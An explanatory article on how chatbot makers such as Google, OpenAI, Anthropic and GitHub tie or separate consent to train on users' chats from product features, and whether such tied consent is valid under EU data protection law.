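# Consent to AI training tied to product features, and its effect on what chatbots learn

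## What happens to a chat used for training, and what is bundled consent?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. Much of that text comes from the web, but some comes from users, because the companies store conversations and train later models on them. Companies usually ask for permission in some form, and a few require it in exchange for something useful, such as a saved chat history. Bundled consent is permission for one use of personal data that a company obtains together with, or as a condition of, something else the user wants. It raises the legal question of whether such permission is valid and the statistical question of whose conversations it brings into the training data.

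### From the chat window to the training data

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot to write a letter requesting sick leave. She mentions her ward and her diagnosis, finds the first draft too stiff, asks for a warmer one, and gives the second draft a thumbs-up.

Companies store chats for different lengths of time, sometimes depending on the user's settings. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keeps new chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, but kept those seen by human reviewers for three years, detached from the user's account.

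According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may train on a user's entire conversation, including any style preferences, but not on raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies them into the chat. Anthropic excludes "incognito" chats, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, excludes "temporary" ones.

The next step is filtering. Anthropic describes automated tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Microsoft promises to remove names, phone numbers, addresses and similar identifiers before training, and King and colleagues found no other developer whose policies made such a specific promise about chats. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI itself warns the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove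 too little when it has little context. Even if a filter removed every name, the nurse's ward and diagnosis together might identify her. King and colleagues add that a conversation about an illness often reveals how the person came to have it, which is more than the diagnosis alone would reveal.

A person may then read the chat. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. Part of their job was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with them. The contractors see no usernames, but Constantin adds that they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows past uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives. Anthropic confirmed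 that it also uses human review for users who have switched training on, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Such precautions have failed at least once at Meta, where, according to King and colleagues, reporters identified a person from chat data that contractors had shared with them.

Someone who works with the OpenAI prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea that people review their chats. OpenAI's policies did mention human review when King and colleagues read them in 2025, and warned users not to type anything they would not want others to see, but consumers rarely read such documents.

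Hundreds of reviewers can read only a small fraction of what more than 900 million ChatGPT users write. Some selection must therefore happen between storage and review, in addition to any filtering by users' settings.

After that, the company could use the nurse's chat in several ways. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages of development as data preparation, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text of all sorts. Chats are probably most useful in post-training, which shapes how the model answers people. The company can use the conversation as an example dialogue, perhaps after a contractor has improved the reply, and adjust the model to make it more likely to give that reply to that request. It can also use the chat as preference data, a record that somebody liked one reply better than another.

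The chat could also help train a safety classifier, a model that detects scams, abuse and other forbidden uses. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train such models even if the user has not allowed general training.

It is hard for outsiders to tell which of these routes a given chat takes. King and colleagues found no details in the policies about how any developer stores and processes chats before training.

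### Preference tuning and feedback

Preference tuning means training a model to give answers that people rate higher. People cannot rate every answer a chatbot might produce, so companies commonly build a reward model, a second model that scores answers by predicting how people would judge them.

The raw material is usually pairs of answers. Take the nurse's two drafts, and suppose a rater prefers the warm one. The reward model gives each draft a score, r(warm) and r(stiff), and in the standard method those scores imply a probability that a person will prefer the warm draft:

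P(warm preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(warm) − r(stiff)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. That chance rises to about 73% if the first answer leads by one point, and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded judgements as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training pushes the chatbot towards the kind of answer that scores well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs of judged answers. Either way, the result depends on the recorded judgements, so people who supplied none have no influence on it unless the company corrects for their absence.

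The nurse's thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a rating that a user gives on purpose. When a Claude user presses the thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID and may train on it. Anthropic describes this separately from the general training setting, which suggests that a user who has refused training can still hand over a conversation by rating one reply in it.

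Her request for a warmer draft is implicit feedback because it suggests, without a rating, that the first draft fell short. Such signals are plentiful and take no effort from the user, but they are easy to misread. If she had closed the window after the first draft, the letter could have been fine or she could have given up. Companies' policies do not make clear how much they rely on these signals. King and colleagues recorded user feedback as a single category, without separating ratings from behaviour, and found that only Anthropic and Google explicitly stated that they trained on it.

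### What six developers' policies allow

Before training on users' chats, a company has to decide what counts as permission. Under an opt-in, training is off until the user allows it. Under an opt-out, training is on until the user refuses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through training on people's conversations "unless you opt out". Under an active choice, there is no default and the user has to pick.

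King and colleagues at Stanford University studied which of these the large American developers use. They collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. These were the main privacy policies, the sub-policies linked from them, and help pages that a user could reach from the chatbot. By some estimates, the six companies hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The researchers coded the documents by hand, using a scheme drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each coder's work.

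Their main finding is that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The word "appear" is needed because Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice inside its Nova chatbot that Amazon might use people's interactions to develop its services, "including AI models". They therefore marked Amazon as "not specified" in their summary table.

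Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI let users opt out of having their chats used for training, while Meta gave no clear way to do so. Google's position was unclear enough that King and colleagues list it in their text among the companies with no clear opt-out, but in their table among those that offered one. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six companies appeared to train on chats from users under 18, though Google did so only if the teenager opted in.

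Developers typically left enterprise chats out of training unless the organisation chose to share them. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which companies get by default a protection that consumers have to look for. The chats available for training therefore come overwhelmingly from personal accounts, whatever individual users decide.

This study examined documents, which limits what it can show. Where a policy stated that a company "may" train on chats, the researchers generally assumed that it does. That is a sensible reading of a privacy policy, but they did not observe any training. They also argue that most users will leave the default alone, but they base this on general research about defaults and did not count how many chatbot users switch training off.

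The clearest change since May 2025 is at Anthropic, which replaced its opt-in with a choice that users had to make by 8 October 2025. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records that this deadline was postponed from 28 September. King and colleagues already count the change as a move to opt-out. In September 2026, Barrett (2026) found in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations by default, and James (2026) published opt-out instructions for six of them, including Meta AI, in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

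### Bundled consent and the arrangements people confuse with it

The term "bundled consent" comes from privacy regulation. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, says in *Key concepts* (2022) that an organisation bundles consent when it combines several requests to collect, use or disclose personal information and does not let the person choose among them. OAIC's *Consent to the handling of personal information* gives the example of a medical practice with a single form that covers medical research, direct marketing and disclosure to a marketing company. A patient who wants to help the research must also accept the marketing. The regulator worries that this can undermine the voluntary nature of consent.

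That definition is about several uses of data in one request. With chatbots, consent is often bundled with part of the product, so the wider sense of the term, permission as a condition of getting something else the user wants, fits them better. The same concern applies, because OAIC's test of whether consent is voluntary includes the alternatives open to a person who refuses and how serious the consequences of refusal are.

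Four arrangements tend to get lumped together in arguments about this, and they put different kinds of pressure on the user.

A **tied feature** is a function, such as saved history, that the company switches off or limits for anyone who does not allow training. Tying a feature to training in this way is bundled consent in the full sense. How much a person loses by refusing depends on how much they use the feature.

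**A pre-set switch inside a terms update.** The company asks users to accept new terms and, in the same window, shows a training switch already set to "on". Users who refuse training keep every feature, but they have to notice the switch. Anthropic's 2025 update was similar, with the new terms and the training decision in one pop-up. Anthropic calls it a choice, and users did have to make a selection to keep using Claude. King and colleagues classify it as training by default. Both descriptions can be true, because a person who clicks through in a hurry has formally made a choice and has also accepted the company's preset.

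A company can offer a discount or free allowance to users who agree to share their data for training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products by default but lets organisations opt to share it, and a company could easily attach a credit to such a setting. Unlike with a tied feature, someone who refuses can still buy the same product, though this option helps a student who cannot afford the full price much less than it helps a software firm.

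ChatGPT's current training setting is close to a stand-alone switch with no penalty for turning it off. Brigham Young University's guide *ChatGPT privacy, model training and more* says that turning training off changes nothing in the experience and leaves chat history available. OpenAI also keeps its memory controls in a different menu from the training setting. But the switch is on by default, so OpenAI treats people who have never opened the menu as having given permission. OAIC regards such silence as ambiguous, since a person who does not object may agree or may not have noticed.

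These designs affect which chats enter the training data as well as the quality of the permission. For example, the nurse's chatbot might save old conversations only for users who allow training. She reuses her letters every month, so she reluctantly allows it. A colleague who opens the chatbot twice a year refuses and loses nothing he cares about. Tying the feature to consent casts doubt on whether the nurse agreed freely, and it also puts her chats into the training data while leaving her colleague's out. If the company untied the feature, she might refuse too, and the company would then have permissions that were more freely given and a different set of conversations. The example can't show how large that difference is among real users, which is an empirical question.

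## Which chatbot features depend on allowing training?

Until late 2026, a single setting in Google's Gemini, Keep Activity, controlled both whether Gemini saved a person's chats and whether Google trained on them. Turning it off also disconnected Gemini from Gmail and other apps. In November 2026, Google announced that it would separate chat history from training, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT in 2024. Large developers now more commonly turn training on by default but let users turn it off without losing any features.

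### What refusing training cost Gemini users

Keep Activity, formerly Gemini Apps Activity, was on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to Google's help page. While it was on, Google saved chats and used them to develop its services, including by training AI models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the questions and answers published with it in August 2026 mention the costs of turning it off in several places. A user who did so lost:

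- saved history, since new chats no longer appeared in the account, although Gemini could still use the last 24 hours of a chat as context;
- most connected apps, including Gmail, Drive, Maps and Photos, so that Gemini could no longer find a booking in an email;
- Gemini Spark, a trial feature in which Gemini carries out tasks with a remote browser and a remote computer;
- calling and messaging through Gemini on a smartwatch.

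The chatbot itself still worked, and on an Android phone it could still place calls, send texts and WhatsApp messages, and operate the device. Users kept any Gems (customised versions of Gemini) they had made, but Google did not save their chats with the Gems.

Some of these losses have an obvious technical reason. Gemini can't show an old chat that Google has not saved, and an agent that runs scheduled tasks needs some record of them. That explains why Google would store chats, but none of these features needs it to train a later model on them. Even the need for storage doesn't easily explain the loss of connected apps, because looking something up in an email takes seconds and Google kept every chat for 72 hours anyway.

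Google had already relaxed this restriction once. Turning the setting off used to disable the phone, messaging and WhatsApp functions too, but in 2025 Google made them available either way. HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* describes how an unclear email about the change alarmed users, although the change gave them more control. If WhatsApp could work without Keep Activity, Gmail probably could have too. Google's notice said only that the other apps were unavailable "at this time".

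Paying for Gemini did not remove the tie between training and features. The anoni.net community (2026) checked Google's help pages on 8 November for *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* and found no distinction between free and paid plans. In *Feature Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, one subscriber had already complained that paying users had to choose between the context of their ongoing projects and their privacy, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offered both. The post drew two likes, so it is weak evidence of how widely people shared the complaint, but it does describe who lost most by refusing training, namely people with long-running projects and confidential material.

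A user could also refuse training for one conversation at a time by opening a temporary chat, which Google did not train on. The user lost only that chat's history, much less than they would lose by turning the whole setting off, but they had to know in advance that the conversation would be sensitive.

Google did not always mention that users would lose features when it told them how to refuse. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes a notice in Gemini that said people review some saved chats and told users to turn the setting off if they wanted to prevent this in future. The quoted text does not mention losing history or apps.

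### What turning the setting off did not stop

Refusing to allow training affected only future chats. If a human reviewer had already seen an old conversation, Google kept its copy even after the user deleted it.

There was also an exception for anonymised data. Under Google's August notice, Gemini's settings do not control whether Google processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. This exception may explain a confusing entry in ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Activity Opt-Out Mechanism*, a record kept by a service that monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas quotes a May 2026 version of the notice under which Google could still use chats to improve its models with the setting off. Google's pages from August and October contradict that as a general rule, stating that with Keep Activity off, future chats "won't be used to train our AI models" unless the user sends feedback.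 Those pages are newer and come from Google itself, so they are the better guide to the terms just before the split.

Google did not train on audio, or on video and shared screens from Gemini Live, the spoken version of the chatbot, unless users turned on a separate setting. But the Keep Activity setting covered transcripts, so if the nurse had dictated her sick-leave letter, Google could by default have trained on her words but not her voice. Google could therefore already ask about training separately from storage, and did so for the kind of data that people may find most intrusive.

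### Whether Memory still depended on Keep Activity

Memory lets Gemini use what it has learned from earlier chats, so people don't have to repeat themselves. Memory used to require the Keep Activity setting. ConductAtlas recorded on 30 April 2026 that Google had deleted the sentence stating this requirement, which is also missing from Google's 26 October description of Memory.

In practice, the release was probably only partial. Memory draws on the chats saved in a user's Gemini activity, and new chats were not saved there when Keep Activity was off. Someone who refused training could presumably leave Memory on, but it could use only old conversations. The user could still type instructions for Gemini to remember.

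Memory has its own switch, which Google turned on by default when it introduced the feature in the UK, according to *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory for users covered by EU or UK data protection law. Whether a switch that is already on can amount to consent depends on that law.

### Google separates history from training

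Gemini users can now save their chats and separately refuse to let Google train generative AI models on them. Google announced the change on 16 November 2026 and planned to introduce it worldwide over the following weeks, according to Aubard (2026) in *Vos conversations Gemini ne doivent plus forcément servir à entraîner l’IA*. Google presented the change as giving people more control. It also plans to let users of its search engine keep their search history out of AI training, as Bonggolto (2026) reports in *You can soon block Google's AI from training on your Search history*.

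The effect of separating history from training depends heavily on whether the new training switch is on or off by default, and press accounts differ. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, writes that both settings are off by default and lists the steps for turning them on. Сизов (2026), in a more specific Ukrainian report, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, writes that both are initially off for people who had already turned Keep Activity off. History stays on for everyone else, and they can decide separately about training, but he does not say whether their training switch is initially on or off.

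The second account is more plausible, because switching off every existing user's history would disrupt the product for people who never asked for that. It leaves open what happens to users who had Keep Activity on, the most important case because the setting was on by default and they are presumably the large majority. If Google carries their old setting over, it will keep training on their chats until they object, and Gemini will have moved from a tied feature to a pre-set switch. If Google starts them at "off", Gemini will have moved to an opt-in, a far bigger change.

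It is also unclear what happens to the connected apps and Spark. They might depend on the new history setting. Users could then have them without allowing training, but would have to let Google store their chats for the long term.

Turning off chat storage now protects users less than it used to. Google kept chats for 72 hours when the setting was off, and will now keep them for around two months. Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, notes that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and that Anthropic does the same with Claude's incognito chats by default, though both may keep some for longer. Google says that as AI systems become more capable, it wants to invest more in protecting "Google, its users, and the public", partly with human reviewers. When Dellinger asked why this required keeping chats longer, Google declined to comment and referred him to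 its blog post. Google states that it does not train its models on temporary chats, despite storing them for longer.

### ChatGPT tied history to training for a year

In April 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a single switch for both chat history and training. Turning it off kept new conversations out of training, but also out of the history sidebar. OpenAI stored these conversations for 30 days in case it needed to check them for abuse, then deleted them. It hoped users would find the switch easier than the existing opt-out form.

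People who submitted that form could refuse training and keep their chat history, so OpenAI was able to treat the two separately from the start. Users who didn't know about the form and opted out the easier way lost their history.

In April 2024 OpenAI separated chat history from training in ChatGPT's settings and offered temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history. According to OpenAI's help page *What if I want to keep my history on*, as it stood in June 2026, users can still keep their history and stop OpenAI from training on new conversations by switching off "Improve the model for everyone". The setting is on by default, even on the paid Plus and Pro plans, and voice conversations have a separate control. OpenAI's exemption for business products covers the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans and the API, which software developers use to access its models.

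ChatGPT is good evidence that a company can offer saved history on a very large scale without requiring users to allow training. It is weaker evidence about how much training data the company loses by doing so. OpenAI still trains on the chats of everyone who leaves the training setting on, and if most people do, it may have lost very little.

### Pre-set switches at Anthropic and GitHub

Anthropic did not take any features away from users who refused training in its 2025 terms prompt. Their answer changed only how long Anthropic stored their data, which was five years if they allowed training and 30 days if they refused. The prompt therefore bundled training with longer storage, though it tied neither to a feature.

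Anthropic said that training on chats would improve later models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. It said it needed to store chats longer because models take a long time to develop, with those released in 2025 having begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and because it wanted data over longer periods to train the systems that detect misuse. Training is harder to separate from storage than from chat history, because a company cannot train on a chat it has deleted. But a two-year development cycle does not by itself explain storing chats for five years, so the case for the full period depends more on detecting misuse.

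The prompt covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding tool Claude Code through those plans. It applied to new chats and to old ones that a user reopened. Anthropic exempted its services for businesses, governments and education, as well as its API.

In March 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced that from 24 April it would train on data from its programming assistant, Copilot, unless users opted out. This data includes what programmers type, what Copilot suggests, and the surrounding code. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not to Business or Enterprise. Copilot users who did nothing were included, whereas Anthropic's users had to make a selection before they could continue. Users who opted out kept the same features, and those who had already opted out of an earlier data-collection setting did not have to do so again.

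GitHub's main reason was to improve the quality of Copilot's suggestions. It had first built its models from public data and hand-written code samples, then added data from Microsoft employees who used Copilot. GitHub reported that adding the employee data raised the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers keep, in several programming languages. It argued that data from ordinary users would extend the improvement to a wider range of work.

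The result is some evidence that such data is useful, which matters for judging whether companies really need it. However, GitHub ran and reported the test itself, and did not give the size of the improvement in its announcement. The result also suggests that a company could use data from its own staff instead and get at least part of the benefit. GitHub could fairly reply that Microsoft's engineers are not typical programmers.

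The person who decides whether Copilot can train on code may not own that code. GitHub said it would not train on private code that is only stored on its site, but that it could train on private code Copilot processes while someone is using it. If a freelancer on a Pro plan leaves the training setting on while working on a client's program, parts of the client's code can enter the training data.

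### Free use in return for data

Some companies make the exchange explicit, mostly with software developers. Under Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API, developers on the free tier let Google use their prompts and the model's replies to improve its products, with help from human reviewers. Google did not do this with paying customers' data, and it warned free users not to submit confidential or personal information. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom got the paid tier's data terms even when they paid nothing.

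In 2025, OpenAI offered some organisations free daily use of its API if they agreed to share data that it would otherwise have left out of training. The largest allowances were a million tokens a day on its bigger models and ten million on its smaller ones. A token is a word or part of a word.

These offers improve on Keep Activity by making the price visible. A developer can look up what the same tokens would cost and decide whether the data is worth that much, whereas a Gemini subscriber could not pay for saved history without training. The weakness is that a developer's data often consists of what other people type. A student who builds a homework helper on a free tier saves money by sharing the conversations of pupils who may not know that Google is involved.

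### Feedback buttons

Like Claude's thumbs button, feedback features in Google's and OpenAI's chatbots can send a chat to training after a user has refused. With Keep Activity off, Google still collected any feedback the user submitted, along with the last 24 hours of chats and their contents, such as uploaded files and data from connected apps. Google could use all of this to develop its machine-learning technologies. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation when a person rates a reply, whatever their training setting.

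Google says that the surrounding chats help it understand the feedback, and that human review is necessary to identify and report problems, which the law sometimes requires. Both reasons are reasonable. A complaint about a bad answer is often impossible to assess without the question that led to it. But they are less convincing as reasons to include a whole day of chats, some of which may be unrelated to the complaint.

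Pressing the button is deliberate, so it is closer to an opt-in than anything else in Gemini's old settings. But the user is only deciding to rate a reply. If the nurse had turned training off, asked Gemini about her diagnosis in the morning and given a bad recipe a negative rating in the evening, that rating could have shared the conversation about her diagnosis too.

The terms of the main products compare as follows.

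| Product | Tied to training | Default | What refusal costs | Who is exempt | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Keep Activity | Saved chats, most connected apps, Spark | On for adults | Those features | Work and school accounts may have different terms | August to October 2026 |
| Gemini, after the split | Not history; unclear for apps and Spark | Off for people who had Keep Activity off; accounts differ for others | No loss of history | Not stated in the announcement | November 2026 |
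| ChatGPT, personal plans | No feature since April 2024 | On | No feature | Business, Enterprise, Edu, API | June 2026 |
| Claude, personal plans | Five-year storage | Pre-set to on in the 2025 prompt | No feature | Business, government, education, API | Late 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | No feature | On | No feature | Business, Enterprise | April 2026 |
| Gemini API, free tier | Free use | On | The price of the paid tier | Paying customers; developers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | 2025 |
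| OpenAI API, data sharing | Free daily tokens | Off | The free tokens | Everyone who does not opt in | 2025 |

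## Is consent tied to a feature valid under European data protection law?

Consent to AI training is probably invalid under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if a company requires it for saved history or connected apps. However, the GDPR does not ban the practice outright, and neither of the two leading court cases concerned a chatbot. The issue arises only when a company relies on consent, which is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for using personal data. A company that relies on another basis, such as its legitimate interests, faces a different test.

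### What makes consent valid

Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, which the person gives through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Consent that fails any one of these conditions is invalid. Article 7, which GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces, adds three rules that matter here:

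- A company that asks for consent in a document about other matters too must make the request clearly distinguishable from the rest (Article 7(2)).
- People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful (Article 7(3)).
- Anyone judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether a service is conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need (Article 7(4)). Lawyers call this conditionality.

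Two recitals, explanatory passages that guide how courts read the law, go further than Article 7(4). Under recital 42, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free when people cannot consent separately to different uses of their data, where separate consent would be appropriate, or when a service depends on consent it does not need. Article 7(4) treats that second condition only as a factor to weigh, and much of the disagreement about tied features comes from this difference.

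The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. Its interpretation of the GDPR does not bind the courts, but it is a good guide to what regulators will do. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) describe detriment as a negative consequence of refusing or withdrawing consent, such as extra cost or a worse service. The company has to prove that there is no such detriment.

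One of the EDPB's examples closely resembles a tied chatbot feature. A lifestyle app asks for consent to access the phone's accelerometer, the sensor that registers movement. The app works without it, but the developer wants to study how active its users are. A user agrees but later withdraws her consent, and the app then works only partly. The EDPB counts this as detriment and concludes that her consent was never valid, so the developer must delete the movement data.

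Losing a benefit does not always make consent invalid. In another EDPB example, a fashion retailer asks newsletter subscribers about their shopping preferences to tailor its discounts. Subscribers who withdraw consent go back to general discounts, which the EDPB treats as only the loss of a permissible incentive. The retailer cannot tailor discounts without this data, whereas the lifestyle app could have kept working as before.

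The guidelines also explain granularity, which means asking separately about each purpose. If a retailer asks once for consent both to send its own marketing emails and to share customers' details with other companies in its group, the consent is invalid because customers can't choose separately. Each purpose must also be specific. The EDPB repeats earlier guidance that "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, which is a problem for any chatbot company that describes training simply as improving its services.

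### Planet49 and the pre-ticked box

In 2013, the gaming company Planet49 ran an online prize lottery in Germany. The entry form asked for a name and address and had two checkboxes. The first was empty, and entrants had to tick it to take part. Ticking it allowed sponsors and partners to send them offers. A link led to a list of 57 companies, and Planet49 could pick up to 30 of them itself if entrants did not strike out enough. The second box was already ticked and allowed cookies that tracked entrants' browsing on advertisers' websites.

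A federation of German consumer organisations sued Planet49 over a pre-ticked box for consent to cookies on its lottery entry page. An appeal court in Frankfurt accepted the box because users would realise that they could untick it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, disagreed in *Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände v Planet49 GmbH* (2019). It reasoned that consent requires active behaviour, and that nobody can tell whether a person who left the tick in place agreed or didn't notice the box. It added that consent must relate to the particular use of data, so pressing the button to enter the lottery did not signal agreement to cookies.

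The judgment therefore rules out treating an untouched "on" switch as consent. OpenAI cannot rely on consent to train on the chats of Europeans who have never opened ChatGPT's training setting, and would need another legal basis. Google has the same problem with its Memory feature in the UK, which has kept these GDPR rules. It names consent as its legal basis but turned the feature on by default, so it would have to point to some other step at which users actively agreed. Anthropic's 2025 prompt did make users press a button, but the training switch was pre-set to "on". Pressing that button to accept new terms looks much like pressing the button to enter the lottery, which the court did not accept as consent to a pre-ticked box.

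Entrants had to tick the first checkbox to take part, so it was a clear case of tied consent. But the German court had not asked whether such consent was freely given, and the CJEU expressly declined to consider the question.

### Meta v Bundeskartellamt and the equivalent alternative

The CJEU came closer to the issue four years later, in a case about Facebook. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 113/23* (2023), people who registered with Facebook accepted general terms under which its owner, Meta, collected data about their activities on and off the social network and linked it to their accounts. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that users had not validly consented to this. The German court hearing the dispute asked the CJEU, among other things, whether people could freely consent at all when the company asking was dominant.

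In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that users of a dominant company's service could validly consent to the use of their data. But dominance was an important factor against the company, which had to prove that consent was free. Users had to be able to refuse particular uses of data that the contract did not need, without giving up the service entirely. Meta therefore had to offer them, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without those uses. The court also considered it appropriate for users to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook, which they could not reasonably expect Meta to process. Without that option, their consent to that use was presumed not to be free.

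The judges also ruled that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to something the company promises in the contract, not just useful. When a service has several parts that can work independently, each part needs its own assessment. They doubted that even personalised content was necessary for a social network, although users may well like it.

The CJEU left the German court to apply all this to the facts. It did not explain what makes an alternative equivalent or a fee appropriate.

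### Consent or pay

The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg regulators then asked the EDPB about "consent or pay", where users either allow the use of their data for a purpose such as advertising or pay for a version without that use. The EDPB's *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) concludes that in most cases large platforms will not get valid consent to behavioural advertising if they offer only these two options. The EDPB wants platforms to consider a free third option with less intrusive advertising. It accepts that they need not always offer services free, but rejects treating personal data as a tradeable commodity.

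The opinion covers only behavioural advertising by large platforms, so it applies to chatbot training by analogy. Three parts of it carry over well.

The EDPB treats an alternative as equivalent if it differs only in ways that the missing data makes unavoidable. A lower-quality version, or one with functions removed for other reasons, is unlikely to qualify. The alternative must also come from the same company. If a competitor's product counted, the validity of consent given to one company would depend on what another company sold.

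In its guidance on granularity, the EDPB lists content personalisation, service development and service improvement as separate purposes that one blanket consent cannot cover. Saving a chat so that a user can return to it and training a new model on it differ at least as much as those purposes do.

The opinion also describes how users become locked in to a service because they may lose their search history, saved preferences and other material they have built up if they leave. The EDPB advises particular caution when a company attracts users with a free service and only later makes them choose between paying and consenting.

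The analogy between chatbots and social networks is weaker on fees. Advertising pays for a free social network, so each user who refuses it costs the platform revenue. A chatbot company that leaves a user's chat out of training loses only a small amount of data, and may still earn subscription income from that user. It is therefore harder for the company to justify a fee for refusing training as a replacement for lost income, though it could argue that it offers free accounts partly to get access to data.

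The EDPB said it would follow the opinion with broader guidelines, but its list of documents on *Consent* still showed none in June 2026. The EU is developing more specific rules for "gatekeepers", the large platforms it regulates under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). A recital of the DMA, quoted in the EDPB's opinion, says gatekeepers should not make "certain functionalities" conditional on consent to combining data. In October 2025 the EDPB and the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the DMA and the GDPR interact. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, gatekeepers would need separate consent to combine data from different services, including for AI training, and could not rely on legitimate interests instead. Google's parent company is a gatekeeper, so this could affect Gemini more directly than a stand-alone chatbot if Gemini draws on data from Google Maps.

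### The argument that the law permits tying

Critics of the EDPB's position can argue that Article 7(4) requires "utmost account" to be taken of conditionality but does not ban tied consent, so conditionality is one important factor among others. The presumption against tied consent appears only in a recital, and companies can rebut it. The EDPB concedes in its 2020 guidelines that the article is not absolute, but expects valid tied consent to be "highly exceptional".

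The Meta judgment also gives the critics some support. Barczentewicz, in *A First Take on the European Commission’s DMA Decision Against Meta*, points out that the CJEU accepted that a dominant company can obtain valid consent and allowed for a paid alternative. In his view, the EDPB's guidance arguably stretches "freely given" beyond this. Kuenzler, in *Meta’s peculiar acumen*, also reads the judgment as letting dominant social media companies offer a paid version to people who refuse consent. In Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPBs ongoing work on ‘Consent or Pay’ Models* (2024), industry associations similarly warn that the EDPB's opinion conflicts with the case law and could undermine the funding of some online services. The associations have a commercial interest in the outcome, but whether the opinion conflicts with the case law does not depend on that interest.

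In ruling 17278/2018, Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, considered a newsletter on finance, tax, law and employment that people could receive only if they agreed to advertising. The court held that a website may impose such a condition when its service is replaceable and users can give it up without great sacrifice. It still required specific consent, so the website had to tell users at least what kinds of products would be advertised. The court was applying Italy's older privacy code, so the ruling has limited weight under the GDPR.

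Consent to a chatbot's terms might pass the Italian test at signup but could fail it later, even if the company has changed nothing. A new user can easily switch to a rival chatbot. After two years, the chatbot may hold hundreds of conversations about the person's work, which makes leaving it a much greater sacrifice.

Chatbot companies can also argue that refusing consent doesn't shut users out of the service. A Gemini user who refused training could still use the chatbot, whereas someone who refused to tick Planet49's first box could not enter the lottery, and the CJEU was concerned in Meta about users having to give up Facebook entirely. If the law requires only that people who refuse can still use the service, tied features are lawful. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the word "equivalent" in the Meta judgment, because if a reduced service were always enough, a company could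 satisfy the CJEU by offering almost nothing to people who refuse.

### Assessing an assistant that ties history and email to training

A simplified version of Gemini's old setting would be an assistant with a single switch. When it is on, the company saves the user's chats, lets the assistant search the user's email, and trains later models on the chats. When it is off, the company does none of these things, and the chatbot retains nothing from one conversation to the next. In this example, the company relies on consent for training and the switch is off by default, so the Planet49 ruling on pre-set choices is not an obstacle.

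As with Gemini, chat history requires stored chats and email search requires access to the inbox, but neither requires training. The company can generally base the storage and email access on its contract with the user, without asking for consent. It may argue that the contract also covers training because training improves the whole product, but under the Meta judgment the processing must be indispensable to the contract, and improving the product does not meet that test. Article 7(4) therefore applies to the training, and under recital 43 the consent is presumed not to be freely given.

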